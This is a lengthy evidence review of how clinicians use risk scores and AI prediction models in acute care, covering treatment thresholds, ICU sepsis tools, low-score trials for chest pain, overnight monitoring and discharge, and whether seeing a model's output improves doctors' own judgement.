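*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a different rule for this case. A doctor should treat when the patient's risk without treatment is greater than the harm of the treatment divided by its relative risk reduction, the proportion of events it prevents. The paper's example, from outside acute care, is patients who had already taken a blood thinner for 6 to 12 months after a clot. In a trial, 7.1% of those who then received a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those who kept taking a blood thinner,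 a relative reduction of 81%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the drug's added bleeding risk at 4.8% and count a bleed as equally bad as a clot. The threshold is then 4.8% divided by 0.81, or 5.9%, so a patient with a 7.1% risk should continue. If the drug worked half as well, the threshold would double to about 12%, and a patient with the same 7.1% risk should stop.

A patient with a higher risk score can have less reason to be treated than a patient with a lower one. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 3% of patients, and prevents a twentieth of deaths from illness A and half of deaths from illness B. If a patient has a 40% risk of dying from illness A, the treatment lowers that risk by 2 percentage points, which is less than the 3% risk of serious harm. If a patient has a 10% risk of dying from illness B, it lowers that risk by 5 points, which is more than the risk of harm.

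Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that a test's sensitivity and specificity are irrelevant to this kind of decision because nobody doubts the diagnosis. That works for a patient known to be prone to clots, but less well on a hospital ward, where someone with a 20% risk of deterioration may have bleeding, an infection or a clot, each of which needs a different treatment. A test can still be very useful there, but the formula then requires the probability of bleeding or of a clot, and a deterioration score doesn't give either. A doctor can use the score to identify a patient who deserves a closer look, but not to choose which test to order.

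### Where clinicians put their own thresholds

Clinicians don't seem to use the treatment thresholds that formulas give. The best numbers come from tuberculosis, which is mostly treated outside acute care. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found that physicians who were asked directly mostly said they would not treat below a 20% to 50% probability of TB. Calculations from the benefits and harms of treatment gave 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death from unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease, while the calculations count the two equally.

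Some of the variation is reasonable. In one of the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, researchers inferred thresholds from clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. A rapid sputum test was worth doing for a stable hospital patient if the probability of tuberculosis was between 8% and 97%, and for an unstable one if it was between 0.08% and 23%. At a probability of 30%, the stable patient should therefore have the test and the unstable one should be treated immediately.

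A fixed colour band, like the yellow one at RWJBarnabas, can't identify the patients who need more information, because the right range of scores depends on the disease, the available test and how long the patient can safely wait.

### Intensive care doctors with a moderate score

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at what doctors do with moderate scores, in a study of sepsis treatment in intensive care. The hard choices there concern fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels). Fluid can restore the circulation, but too much can collect in the lungs, and doctors may later have to remove it with diuretics.

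The researchers joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds at four hospitals in one academic system, and interviewed some of the staff. They then asked 25 fellows, doctors training in a specialty after finishing their general training, to think aloud over video while deciding how to treat four patients. They took the cases from old hospital records, changed the patients' names, and chose cases that were complicated. Each fellow had the software's help with three of the four patients.

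The software came in seven versions. One listed how a patient was typical or unusual. Two showed a single risk, either of receiving vasopressors after 12 hours or of dying in hospital. Two recalculated those risks for whatever treatment the fellow selected. One showed what other doctors had done, and the last recommended a treatment.

The displayed risks all depended on a search for similar patients. The researchers trained a neural network on about 15,000 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis. The network learned to restore deliberately damaged versions of their records, and in doing so it came to place similar patients close together. For each new case, the software found the 100 most similar patients. If 50 of them had received vasopressors, the displayed risk was 50%. This method is easy to explain to a doctor, and several fellows liked having what one called "true data".

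The treatment-specific risks need more caution. They come from comparing similar patients who had and had not received the selected treatment. Doctors had reasons for choosing those treatments, so here again a difference in risk does not establish a benefit from treatment. One fellow was surprised to see that patients did best with neither fluids nor vasopressors, and decided that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. That is possible, but doctors may also have stopped treatment in patients who were already recovering.

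Sivaraman and colleagues report that moderate scores helped fellows decide how much to prioritise finding out more. Their example is a woman in her fifties, eight hours into her stay, whose low blood pressure could have come from sepsis, liver failure or both. The display described her as "as likely as not to require vasopressors". The fellow agreed and proposed a bolus, a quick infusion of 250 to 500 millilitres of fluid, to see whether her blood pressure responded. The bolus was both a treatment and a test. The hospital teams also used treatments this way, and one of their members said, "Response to treatment is diagnostic information".

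This loosely fits the threshold model, since the doctor was unsure and chose a small step that would tell her more before taking a larger one. But the 50% was the chance that doctors would give the woman vasopressors, and her doctor needed to know whether fluid would help. A patient may be likely to get vasopressors because fluid has failed, or because her doctors prefer to start them early.

It is also hard to tell how much the score contributed. The doctor who treated the real woman had no such display and gave her between 100 millilitres and a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. The fellow's plan falls within that range, so a doctor without the score might well have chosen the same plan.

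High and low scores mostly confirmed what fellows already planned. One fellow, treating a woman in her eighties, became more confident about giving fluid before vasopressors after the software predicted that she would not need vasopressors. According to her case notes, fluid might put her on a ventilator, and her real doctor had given diuretics to remove fluid. Nobody knows which plan was better for her, but the prediction had no bearing on what fluid would do to her lungs, so it gave the fellow little reason to be more confident about giving it.

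Many other fellows agreed with a prediction but said it hadn't influenced them, and the researchers did not count those cases as confirmation. When fellows couldn't make sense of a predicted outcome, they often ignored it and looked for reasons to support their own plan. They rarely adopted a suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, and only after it had led them to a new explanation of the case.

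The fellows disagreed about which outcome was worth predicting. One thought death was the right one: "If they don't live, none of those other things matter." Another did not usually think about these patients in terms of mortality and wanted to know how to get them off vasopressors. Fellows who found mortality unhelpful suggested predicting the need for a breathing tube, or the chance of stopping vasopressors safely. Some thought a mortality risk would be more useful when a patient first arrived in the emergency department, or in a conversation with the family. This objection is sensible, because a doctor can't use a 30% risk of death to choose a test if she doesn't know which decision it bears on.

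Some displays seem to have discouraged fellows from gathering information. When the software found no significant difference in risk between treatments, fellows were more likely to pick one and go ahead. "It sounds like you could have done anything here", one concluded. But the software compared at most 100 patients, divided among several treatments, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

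By contrast, a plain statement of what was unusual about a patient led some fellows to investigate further, because it gave them something specific to check, which a risk of 50% does not. The software flagged that a woman in her sixties had a history of heart valve disease, but her notes described a recent normal scan of the valves. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag went back through her record to resolve the contradiction and decided that her heart could cope with more fluid.

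### How much this shows

Each version of the software appeared in only two of the four cases, and five or six fellows saw each pairing of version and case. The researchers did not vary the score while keeping the patient the same, so fellows who saw a moderate score were also looking at a different patient from those who saw a high one. They also did not measure whether any decision was good. The study can suggest ways a score affects a doctor's thinking, but not how often this happens or whether patients would benefit.

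If a fellow wanted to collect more information, the interviewer asked what she would recommend if she couldn't get it before the morning round. This ensured that everyone reached a treatment decision, but it ruled out gathering more information, which is what a moderate score is supposed to prompt. A fellow who would have asked for an ultrasound scan had to suggest a treatment instead, so the study may overstate how often fellows would choose a trial dose of fluid. The fellows also never saw how a patient responded to a trial dose, so nobody could find out whether that information was worth having.

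A bolus given as a test can also do harm. The woman in her fifties was producing no urine, so her body could not easily get rid of extra fluid. In the model, the harm of the test, T, is therefore higher for her than for a patient with healthy kidneys, and a narrower range of risk justifies it. Doctors have the gentler options of raising the patient's legs, which briefly moves blood towards the heart and can be undone at once, or looking at the heart with ultrasound. The intensive care teams used both but pointed out that colleagues can read the results differently. A moderate score does some harm if it leads to a bolus when raising the legs would have answered the question, even though the doctor was right to want to know more.

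### When nobody asked for the number

The fellows knew that the study was about software, and they could look at the software whenever they liked. In many hospitals, though, the score appears whether or not a clinician wants it. Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, studied scores that appear automatically in primary care, where serious illness is rarer than in a hospital and more of the warnings are false.

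In one study, nine general practitioners (GPs) in Cornwall, England, discussed three invented patients with an interviewer. Each patient probably had something minor or already known, and the GPs planned to manage them without admission or urgent referral. The interviewer then added risk information that pointed to something worse: a NEWS2 score (the current version of the National Early Warning Score) suggesting sepsis, a positive D-dimer suggesting a clot in the lungs, or a cancer risk score. In the D-dimer case, a woman was short of breath and had anaemia from heavy periods, which explained her symptoms well, and someone other than the GP had ordered the test.

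The NEWS2 score came to dominate the consultation. One doctor said that it hadn't changed the likely diagnosis but "it still changes how you feel about the consultation". Several felt they had to act on the score, or at least justify not acting, both to the patient and to anyone who might later review the case. Some described ordering tests or referring patients to protect themselves, and disliked doing it. Others overrode the score after looking at its components, arguing that none of the measurements was far from normal, or that the patient's blood pressure might always be low. One dismissed such warnings and accepted the risk.

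The threshold model helps to explain why a score might lead to a test even when the doctor doesn't believe it. In the model, B and H are benefits and harms to the patient. But once a score is recorded, missing the disease also carries a personal risk for the doctor, because a lawyer or an investigator could point to the score afterwards. One of the doctors worried about this with a NEWS2 score of 5. If the doctor counts that risk, the testing threshold falls, and the patient may have a test that is worth doing only for the doctor's sake, even if the probability of disease hasn't changed.

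Nine volunteers from one county, some of whom already knew the interviewer, can't show how common this is. Burns and colleagues also designed the cases to make the information conflict with the doctor's judgement, and one of the three items was a laboratory result, not a score. A hospital doctor sees sicker patients and can get tests faster, so her reaction to the same number may differ, and may more often be justified.

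When the researchers tried out early versions of the cases, doctors often chose to wait or repeat a test. The researchers therefore switched to urgent conditions, which forced doctors to either act on the information or disregard it. This was a reasonable way to study conflict, but like the intensive care study, it discouraged waiting and retesting, which the study might otherwise have measured.

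### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigns clinicians to see the same patients with or without a moderate score, then checks whether those who see the score gather more information and whether they are right to. Without that comparison, the studies cannot distinguish a doctor who ordered a scan because of the score from one who would have ordered it anyway.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) reports a simulation in Turkey in which 231 doctors working in emergency departments checked 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung. They gave an opinion on each X-ray, then saw the findings of image-reading software and decided whether to order a CT scan. Requests for a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. They rose by 32 percentage points when there was a pneumothorax and by 6 points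 when there wasn't, so most of the extra requests were for patients who had one.

Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. For answers given before the software's findings appeared, the researchers counted a doctor as wanting a scan only if she was unsure of the diagnosis. A doctor who had spotted the pneumothorax and also wanted a scan was counted as not wanting one, so if she asked for it afterwards, she seemed to have changed her mind. No group looked at the X-rays twice without the software. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, far more than in ordinary practice. If only 1 in 100 did, the same changes would mean about 3 extra scans for patients with a pneumothorax and 56 for patients without one, for every 1,000 X-rays. The researchers had also left out any image on which the software made a mistake, so it was right every time. It was marking a visible finding, not giving a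 moderate risk of a future event.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger sepsis experiment, with 228 physicians, that measured the quality of decisions. But the experiment compared ways of presenting treatment advice and did not test moderate scores.

The missing experiment would have to let clinicians answer "find out more" and record which test they chose. It would need patients whose diagnosis is known, so that the researchers could separate useful tests from needless ones, and some of the displayed scores would have to be wrong. It should include scores near 50% and scores that are moderate only in the threshold model's sense, such as 6%. It would also have to vary how middling and how imprecise the probabilities are separately, because the two are different. In a hospital,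 the researchers could also count the harm done by the extra tests and the diagnoses those tests brought forward.

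## Does a low score safely spare patients tests and hospital days?

Clinicians usually respond to a high score by doing more, such as ordering a test or calling for help. They respond to a low score by doing less, such as skipping a scan, cancelling overnight checks, or sending a patient home a day early. Patients can benefit a lot from this, since scans expose them to radiation and they sleep little in hospital. But a wrong low score falsely reassures the doctor, and the mistake can stay hidden. A needless scan comes back normal within hours, whereas a patient sent home with a heart attack may turn up days later at a different hospital, and the first doctor may never find out.

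### Why a high negative predictive value can mean little

Negative predictive value, which developers often cite to defend a low score, can be high even when a program misses every case. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a program that labels everyone low-risk is right about 95% of them, so its negative predictive value is 95%. The table compares this program with a coin toss, the score from the first section (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), and hypothetical doctors who work without a score and are more cautious. It assumes 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome.

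| | Patients called low-risk | Missed cases | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everyone low-risk | 1,000 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Toss a coin | 500 | 25 | 95.0% |
| Use the score | 865 | 10 | 98.8% |
| Doctors without the score | 575 | 5 | 99.1% |

The last two percentages are almost the same, but the score misses twice as many cases as the doctors do. It also spares another 290 patients the test, which works out to one more missed case for every 58 more patients spared. That may be acceptable if a patient whose case is missed comes back the next day with worse symptoms, but not if such patients usually die. To judge the trade-off, a hospital needs to know how many cases are missed and how many patients are spared the test per 1,000 patients, both for the score and for clinicians working without it.

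Real models show the same problem. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* lists one that checks the heart tracings of ambulance patients with chest pain for signs of a diseased artery causing the symptoms. Its negative predictive value was 96.1%, but its sensitivity was 71.1%, so it missed nearly three in ten patients with such an artery. The published figures imply that about 11% of the patients had one, so labelling everyone low-risk would have been right about 89% of the time. Another model in the review estimates the chance of a heart attack from age, sex and repeated blood tests. It placed 69.5% of 11,011 patients in its low-risk group with a negative predictive value of 99.7%, or about 3 missed heart attacks per 1,000 low-risk patients. This model is much more useful, but its developers had not at first tested it in live care, where they would have had to compare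 its errors with doctors' errors.

*AI Predictive Model of Mortality and Intensive Care Unit Admission* describes a COVID-19 model that would answer yes or no to whether a patient is at risk of death, and suggests that doctors could send home patients with a "no" because the model has a high negative predictive value. Of 34 patients who had died within 30 days of being sent home, the model identified 30 as at risk. This doesn't show that the model is more accurate than doctors, because the group includes only patients whom doctors sent home. It leaves out everyone they correctly kept in hospital, so the doctors were bound to get none right. The paper also lacks the doctors' reasons for not admitting these patients.

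### Chest pain in the emergency department

Doctors have the most experience using low scores for chest pain, which is common, usually harmless and occasionally fatal. In *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients*, Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues (2009) tested whether showing doctors the probability of acute coronary syndrome would reduce unnecessary care. They used the kind of matching program described in the previous section. Before randomisation, each clinician wrote down their own estimate of the patient's risk. In one group, the clinician and the patient then received a printout showing the computer's estimate as a number and a graph. The other group got no printout.

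Among the 369 patients analysed, 9% of those with the printout had a high-radiation chest scan that found nothing, compared with 20% of those without it. Hospital admissions that ended without a significant cardiovascular diagnosis were less common with the printout (5% compared with 11%), although chance could just about explain that difference. Patients who got the printout were also less likely to be readmitted within a week. The study took place at one hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to a critical review by Washington University (2018), patients could enter only if their doctor had already ordered a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, so the score could spare them only later tests and admissions.

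A later trial at four centres, *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability* (2014), gave clinicians the probabilities of acute coronary syndrome and of a clot in the lungs, along with suggested actions for reducing radiation and cost. Among 541 patients with chest pain and shortness of breath, 25% of those whose clinicians received this information had a substantial dose of radiation to the chest but no serious heart or lung disease, compared with 33% of the control group. Median costs were also lower, at $934 compared with $1,275. Because clinicians received the probabilities and the advice together, the trial can't separate their effects.

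Showing the number alone had a more uneven effect in a much larger and older study, *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), which followed 10,689 patients at ten American emergency departments. A computer calculated each patient's probability of acute cardiac ischaemia and either printed it on the heart tracing or left it off. Doctors had to read the tracing anyway, so they would see the number just as they were deciding where to send the patient.

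The printed probability made the clearest difference for junior doctors working without supervision. They sent home 56% of their patients without ischaemia when they saw it and 45% when they did not. For patients without ischaemia at hospitals with plenty of coronary care beds, the share sent home rose only from 49% to 52%, which could have been chance. Unsupervised juniors may have known less, or they may have wanted support for a decision they were making without a senior colleague.

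### The Australian RAPIDx AI trial

Modern troponin tests are so sensitive that a raised result can come not only from a type 1 heart attack, in which a fatty plaque in a coronary artery ruptures, but also from sepsis, kidney disease or strenuous exercise. Patients whose raised result has one of these other causes may then have coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, with no proven benefit.

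RAPIDx AI tested software that helps emergency doctors tell these patients apart. It randomised 12 hospitals in South Australia, six to the software and six to ordinary care. The software gave the probability of each type of heart injury, an assessment of the patient's outlook, and treatment recommendations, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024). The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem.

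The trial described in the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) failed on its main measure. Within six months, 26.0% of patients at hospitals with the software died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or made an unplanned return to hospital for a heart problem, compared with 26.4% at the other hospitals. But among patients whom the software did not classify as having a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% had angiography at the hospitals with the software, compared with 9.4% elsewhere. Similar outcomes with fewer procedures are a good result for a tool that is supposed to spare people a procedure.

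With only six hospitals in each group, some of that gap could reflect local habits. Medicom's *RAPIDxAI* (2024) also reports an exploratory analysis in which the software seemed to reduce heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths by about a fifth. That analysis excluded 165 patients with the most obvious kind of heart attack and dropped readmissions from the outcome. Changing both the patients and the outcome gives researchers several chances to find a favourable result, so this one needs to be tested in a new trial.

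### Cancelling a routine check

On ordinary wards, much of what a low score could prevent is routine, such as a nurse waking a stable patient at two in the morning to take her blood pressure because nobody has cancelled the standing order. A trial at the University of California, San Francisco, covering 1,930 hospital stays, used a model that predicted whether a patient's vital signs would stay normal overnight. When the predicted chance was above 90%, the doctor received a notice and could cancel the checks from the same screen, or dismiss the notice for an hour or for the day.

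The average number of checks per night fell from 1.41 to 0.97. According to a summary of the trial by the hospital doctor Scaletta, patients had 4.95 hours a night in which they could sleep undisturbed, compared with 4.57 under usual care. The extra 23 minutes did not clearly reduce delirium, the sudden confusion that the researchers hoped to prevent, which affected 11% of patients with the notices and 13% without. In the commentary *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital*, Ko (2022) finds this unsurprising because delirium has many causes, and points out that the patients, whose average age was 53, were younger than those most at risk.

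According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the hospital had already been asking doctors to consider every day whether to reduce checks, so they knew about the problem and were allowed to act on it. The notice identified which patients to consider and made the change easy. *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring* describes a larger model, trained and tested on about 2.3 million admissions, that reached an AUROC of 0.97 for overnight stability. The paper concludes that the model makes it safe to skip checks, but the study measured only how well the model predicts stability, not how patients fare when checks are skipped.

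Stanford has tried the same approach with blood tests. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that alerts doctors ordering repeated blood counts when the next result is likely to be stable. In a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after the alert appeared, 15% fewer than the 1.82 when it was hidden. The researchers found no sign of harm.

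The predictions may have contributed little to this. In the alert's first months, 87% of the model's "stable" predictions were correct, but the model's sensitivity and specificity imply that about 83% of all results were stable. Predicting "stable" for everyone would therefore have been correct about 83% of the time. The alert may have worked mainly by interrupting doctors at the right moment and prompting them to consider whether they needed the test. Adding a third group of doctors who got the same interruption without a prediction would have shown whether this was the case.

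### Deciding who waits for an ambulance

A score can also be low only relative to another patient's. When two people need an ambulance and only one ambulance is free, a dispatcher has to make one of them wait, even if both are quite ill. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested software for this decision in the MADLAD trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already rated low priority over the telephone.

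The model used the nurse's notes and the caller's answers to estimate four outcomes, such as whether the patient would need treatment in the ambulance, and combined them into one score. The dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was lower, but did not show a percentage. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses. In the comparison group, the computer calculated the scores but did not display them.

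The researchers judged who had been sickest by the NEWS2 score from the ambulance crew's first recorded vital signs. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. Ties counted as correct, and choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers evidently learn little from the call about who is sickest, and the software nearly doubled their small advantage over chance.

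The software strongly affected dispatchers' decisions. They chose the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see the mark and 54.0% when they could not. They also decided faster with the mark, taking a median of 96 seconds instead of 202. Had they always followed it, they would have reached the sickest patient first 72.2% of the time. They followed red and orange marks almost equally often, although red marks were right 78.5% of the time and orange marks 67.4%.

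The evidence for better choices is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, partly because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the main result was significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the randomisation when they were assigned to the group without the software, since 200 of the 350 randomisations excluded for breaking the protocol had first gone to that group. The trial measured which patients were sickest when the ambulance came, so it can't show whether waiting harmed anyone.

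### A green score that sent nobody home

The clearest case of a displayed score failing to change behaviour came from New York University. In 2020 its hospitals needed beds, and its researchers had a model that could identify COVID-19 patients who were unlikely to get worse over the next four days. *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge* (Major, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested whether showing clinicians the score would get these patients home sooner. The score updated every 30 minutes and appeared in green, orange or red. Clinicians could add it to their patient lists or find it in a summary report. For half the patients, chosen at random, they saw only a grey "NA".

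Among 1,010 patients who reached green at some point and left hospital alive, the median stay after the first green score was 3.18 days when clinicians could see the score and 3.23 days when they could not. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a half-day reduction.

The model's green scores were informative, so it did not have the fault that the blood-count model may have had. In an earlier test, 93% of green scores were followed by four days without an adverse event, compared with about 56% of all scores, a figure implied by the published results. But the hospital had set the cut-off so that up to one green patient in ten might still have an adverse event, and a doctor could reasonably consider that risk too high to send a patient home. The patients in that test were also receiving hospital care.

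The typical patient also turned green early, within about half a day, when few doctors would be thinking about discharge. A green patient could still have a fever, need oxygen, be in hospital for something other than COVID-19, or be waiting for a nursing home that required a negative test. Major and colleagues add that nobody was assigned to look for newly green patients and arrange their discharge. Of 22 general medicine doctors who regularly treated COVID-19 patients at one hospital, only five had put the score on a patient list.

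In the trials that changed behaviour, a clinician could usually act on the number as soon as it appeared, by leaving out a scan, cancelling a check or dropping a blood test. The number did not need to come with an explicit recommendation, since the chest pain printout and the printed heart tracing had none. But discharge from a ward depends on oxygen, transport, family and a place to go, and a doctor who sees a green score controls few of these. Emergency departments have met similar limits with faster testing, though this evidence doesn't involve a risk score. EMJ's *Rapid Heart Attack Testing and ED Stay* (2026) reports a trial at 20 hospitals in which doctors repeated the troponin test after one hour instead of three. The earlier repeat was about as safe, but patients did not leave the department any sooner.

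The trials differ in too many ways to prove that having a simple action at hand explains their different results. The New York score was also the easiest to overlook, and it was tested during a pandemic. A hospital could test the explanation by giving some wards a green score and others the same score plus a nurse who arranges discharges.

### Were the patients safe?

The table shows the trials' counts of harm as rates per 1,000 patients. The harms differ, so the rows can't be compared.

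| Harm counted | Without the score | With the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or delayed diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome | 5 | 0 | Kline and colleagues |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days of leaving the emergency department | 11 | 9 | European Society of Cardiology |
| Transfer to intensive care, overnight checks trial | 49 | 51 | Scaletta |
| Death within 30 days of discharge, COVID-19 trial | 5 | 12 | Major and colleagues |

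Chance could explain each of these differences, but most of the trials were too small to rule out a serious increase in harm. The first row compares one missed case among 185 patients with none among 184. If a hospital misses no cases in 184 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 16 per 1,000. The overnight trial's result is compatible with anything from 17 fewer to 21 more transfers per 1,000 patients. A trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cases from 5 to 10 per 1,000.

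Older studies had the same weakness. In *Decision rule improves cardiac triage*, Hoffman comments on a rule that reduced unnecessary admissions to monitored beds, entirely by changing where doctors sent very low-risk patients. Of the patients who later had major heart complications, doctors had sent 33 of 35 to a monitored bed while using the rule and 8 of 9 before it. The study found no significant difference, but with only nine patients in the earlier group, it was very unlikely to detect one. The trial of printed probabilities is more reassuring because it was much larger. Doctors sent 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to a coronary care or monitored bed, with or without the printed probability.

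RAPIDx AI comes closest to the required size, with 4,664 discharged patients at hospitals with the software and 4,350 at the others. It also makes the right comparison, between harm after discharge with and without the tool. But at least two-thirds of those patients were outside the main group, who had raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. If the software had led doctors to wrongly send home a few more of the difficult patients, the increase in harm could have been too small to detect among the many easier ones.

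In the COVID-19 trial, eight patients died in the group whose doctors could see the score and three died in the group whose doctors could not. The difference is probably due to chance, since doctors who saw the score did not discharge patients any sooner. Major and colleagues call the display safe, and it was, but a display that doesn't change what doctors do is nearly always safe. The trial therefore can't show that acting on a green score is safe.

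### Why doctors test patients they think are well

Doctors in the first chest pain trial already believed their patients were at low risk. Their estimates averaged 4%, as did the computer's. Yet the printout roughly halved the number of high-radiation scans that found nothing. By contrast, low scores mostly confirmed what the intensive care fellows in the previous section already planned.

Fear of blame, which some of the Cornwall GPs also described, is one possible explanation. *Why clinicians overtest* reviewed 65 articles and found that 34 named fear of malpractice suits as a cause of unnecessary testing. It cites a survey of American emergency physicians in which 97% said that fear of a lawsuit or of missing an unlikely diagnosis led them to order advanced scans they thought unnecessary. A doctor who expects blame for a missed heart attack, but not for a needless scan, can later point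 to a printed risk of 2% to defend the decision. The review also cites studies that did not find malpractice to be a major reason for testing, and the number of articles that mention a cause is weak evidence of how strong it is.

The trial's results have other possible explanations. The printout may have changed some doctors' minds, because two sets of estimates can have the same average and still disagree about individual patients. Patients also saw the printout, and may have been happier to go home without a scan. Of those who got the printout, 49% were very satisfied with the doctor's explanation, compared with 38% of the others.

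The doctor may also be more afraid of hurting someone than of being sued. *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm*, a survey in Massachusetts, asked about the two fears separately because its authors suspected that fear of harm might be the stronger reason for excessive testing. A hospital could ease the fear of a lawsuit with a written policy that supports doctors who follow a low score, but a doctor who is afraid of missing a heart attack needs evidence that the score misses fewer heart attacks than she does.

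## Does seeing a score make clinicians' own judgement more accurate, or less?

Comparing a model with clinicians can show whether its score misses fewer heart attacks than doctors do, but not whether doctors judge better when they see the score. A model can easily outperform doctors and still do little to improve their judgement. To measure this effect, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the score with clinicians who don't. They can also test whether a clinician with the score does better than either the clinician or the score alone.

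News coverage often conflates these comparisons. Medical Brief reports that in April 2026 *Science* published a study comparing a language model's second opinions on emergency patients with those of doctors. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that the headlines relied on 76 patients' charts and two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor. The same comparison with many emergency doctors would still not have shown how a doctor would respond to the model's opinion.

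Suppose a clinician and a model each say whether 100 patients will deteriorate:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 65 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong | 15 | 10 |

The clinician alone is right about 75 patients and the model about 80. They disagree about 25. If she sees the model's answers and tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will be right about 77 or 78 patients on average, which is better than she did alone but worse than the model. To beat the model, she has to settle at least 16 of the 25 disagreements correctly, so she needs some sense of when the model is wrong.

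### Predicting complications during surgery

The Perioperative ORACLE trial tested whether seeing a model's predictions improves clinicians' own. The setting was surgery, slightly outside acute care, but the task was much the same. According to *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists remotely reviewed the records of 5,071 patients. They rated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days. A random half of the reviews included the model's predictions.

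*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that gave each risk as a percentage, such as a 4.5% chance of kidney injury, and listed the features that contributed most to it. Clinicians rated risk on a five-point scale from "very low risk" to "very high risk".

| | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with the model | Model alone, on earlier patients |
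|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.91 |
| AUROC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.62 | 0.75 | |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 | |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Clinicians who saw the model's output clearly moved their judgements towards it, but chance could explain both gains in accuracy.

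Fritz and colleagues concluded that the model did not improve clinicians' performance, which is slightly too strong. They had set 0.07 as the smallest clinically important gain in AUROC, and their results are compatible with gains of up to 0.097 for death and 0.091 for kidney injury. Only 98 patients died, so the estimate for death is very imprecise. The kidney injury result looks more like a small benefit than no benefit.

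Clinicians who saw the model's score still had a much lower AUROC than the model had achieved on earlier patients. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the model may have performed worse on the trial's patients. The clinicians' five-point scale also loses detail, because a clinician who rates two patients "low risk" can't rank one above the other, while the model can separate a 3% risk from a 6% risk.

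The review *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* says that clinicians anchored on their own predictions. Anchoring fits the gap, but it fits the rise in agreement only if clinicians still moved part of the way towards the model's predictions. Some of the rise may also have come from a change in how clinicians used the risk labels. A clinician who learns from the display that 2% is a typical risk of death may start calling such patients "average" risk instead of "low". She would then agree with the model more often without ranking any patient differently.

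In *Intraoperative prediction of post-anaesthesia care unit hypotension*, a smaller study by Palla, Hyland and colleagues, nine anaesthesiologists each made 192 predictions about which patients would have low blood pressure in the recovery room. Their predictions improved when they saw the output of a model with an AUROC of 0.82. Nine participants are too few to outweigh ORACLE, but the study suggests that ORACLE's result doesn't hold for every prediction task.

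### Twenty cases in intensive care

The most favourable result in intensive care comes from *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026). Its model, MDS-ICU, combines a ten-second heart tracing with 801 other features. Four clinicians read 20 patients' records and predicted whether each patient would die in hospital, receive vasopressors, need a ventilator or have failing kidneys. They then reassessed the same cases with the model's probabilities.

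López Alcaraz and colleagues scored each clinician on each task, giving 16 results. Without the model's help, clinicians did worse than the model in nine and better in two, but with it they did worse in five and better in six. The clinicians' Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose by an average of 12% with the model's help. If other studies confirmed this, clinicians using the model would often beat the model alone, which few studies have shown.

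The evidence is limited. About 15% of the patients in the full dataset died in hospital, so a random 20 would include about three deaths. A clinician who correctly predicted one more death would raise her Youden index for that task by about 0.33. If the 12% means 0.12 on the index, each clinician may have corrected only one or two answers per task. No clinician reviewed the cases a second time without the model, so some of those corrections may have come from rereading the record. The use of vasopressors and ventilation also depends on doctors' decisions, as López Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge, so a clinician could judge a patient well and still wrongly predict what another doctor did.

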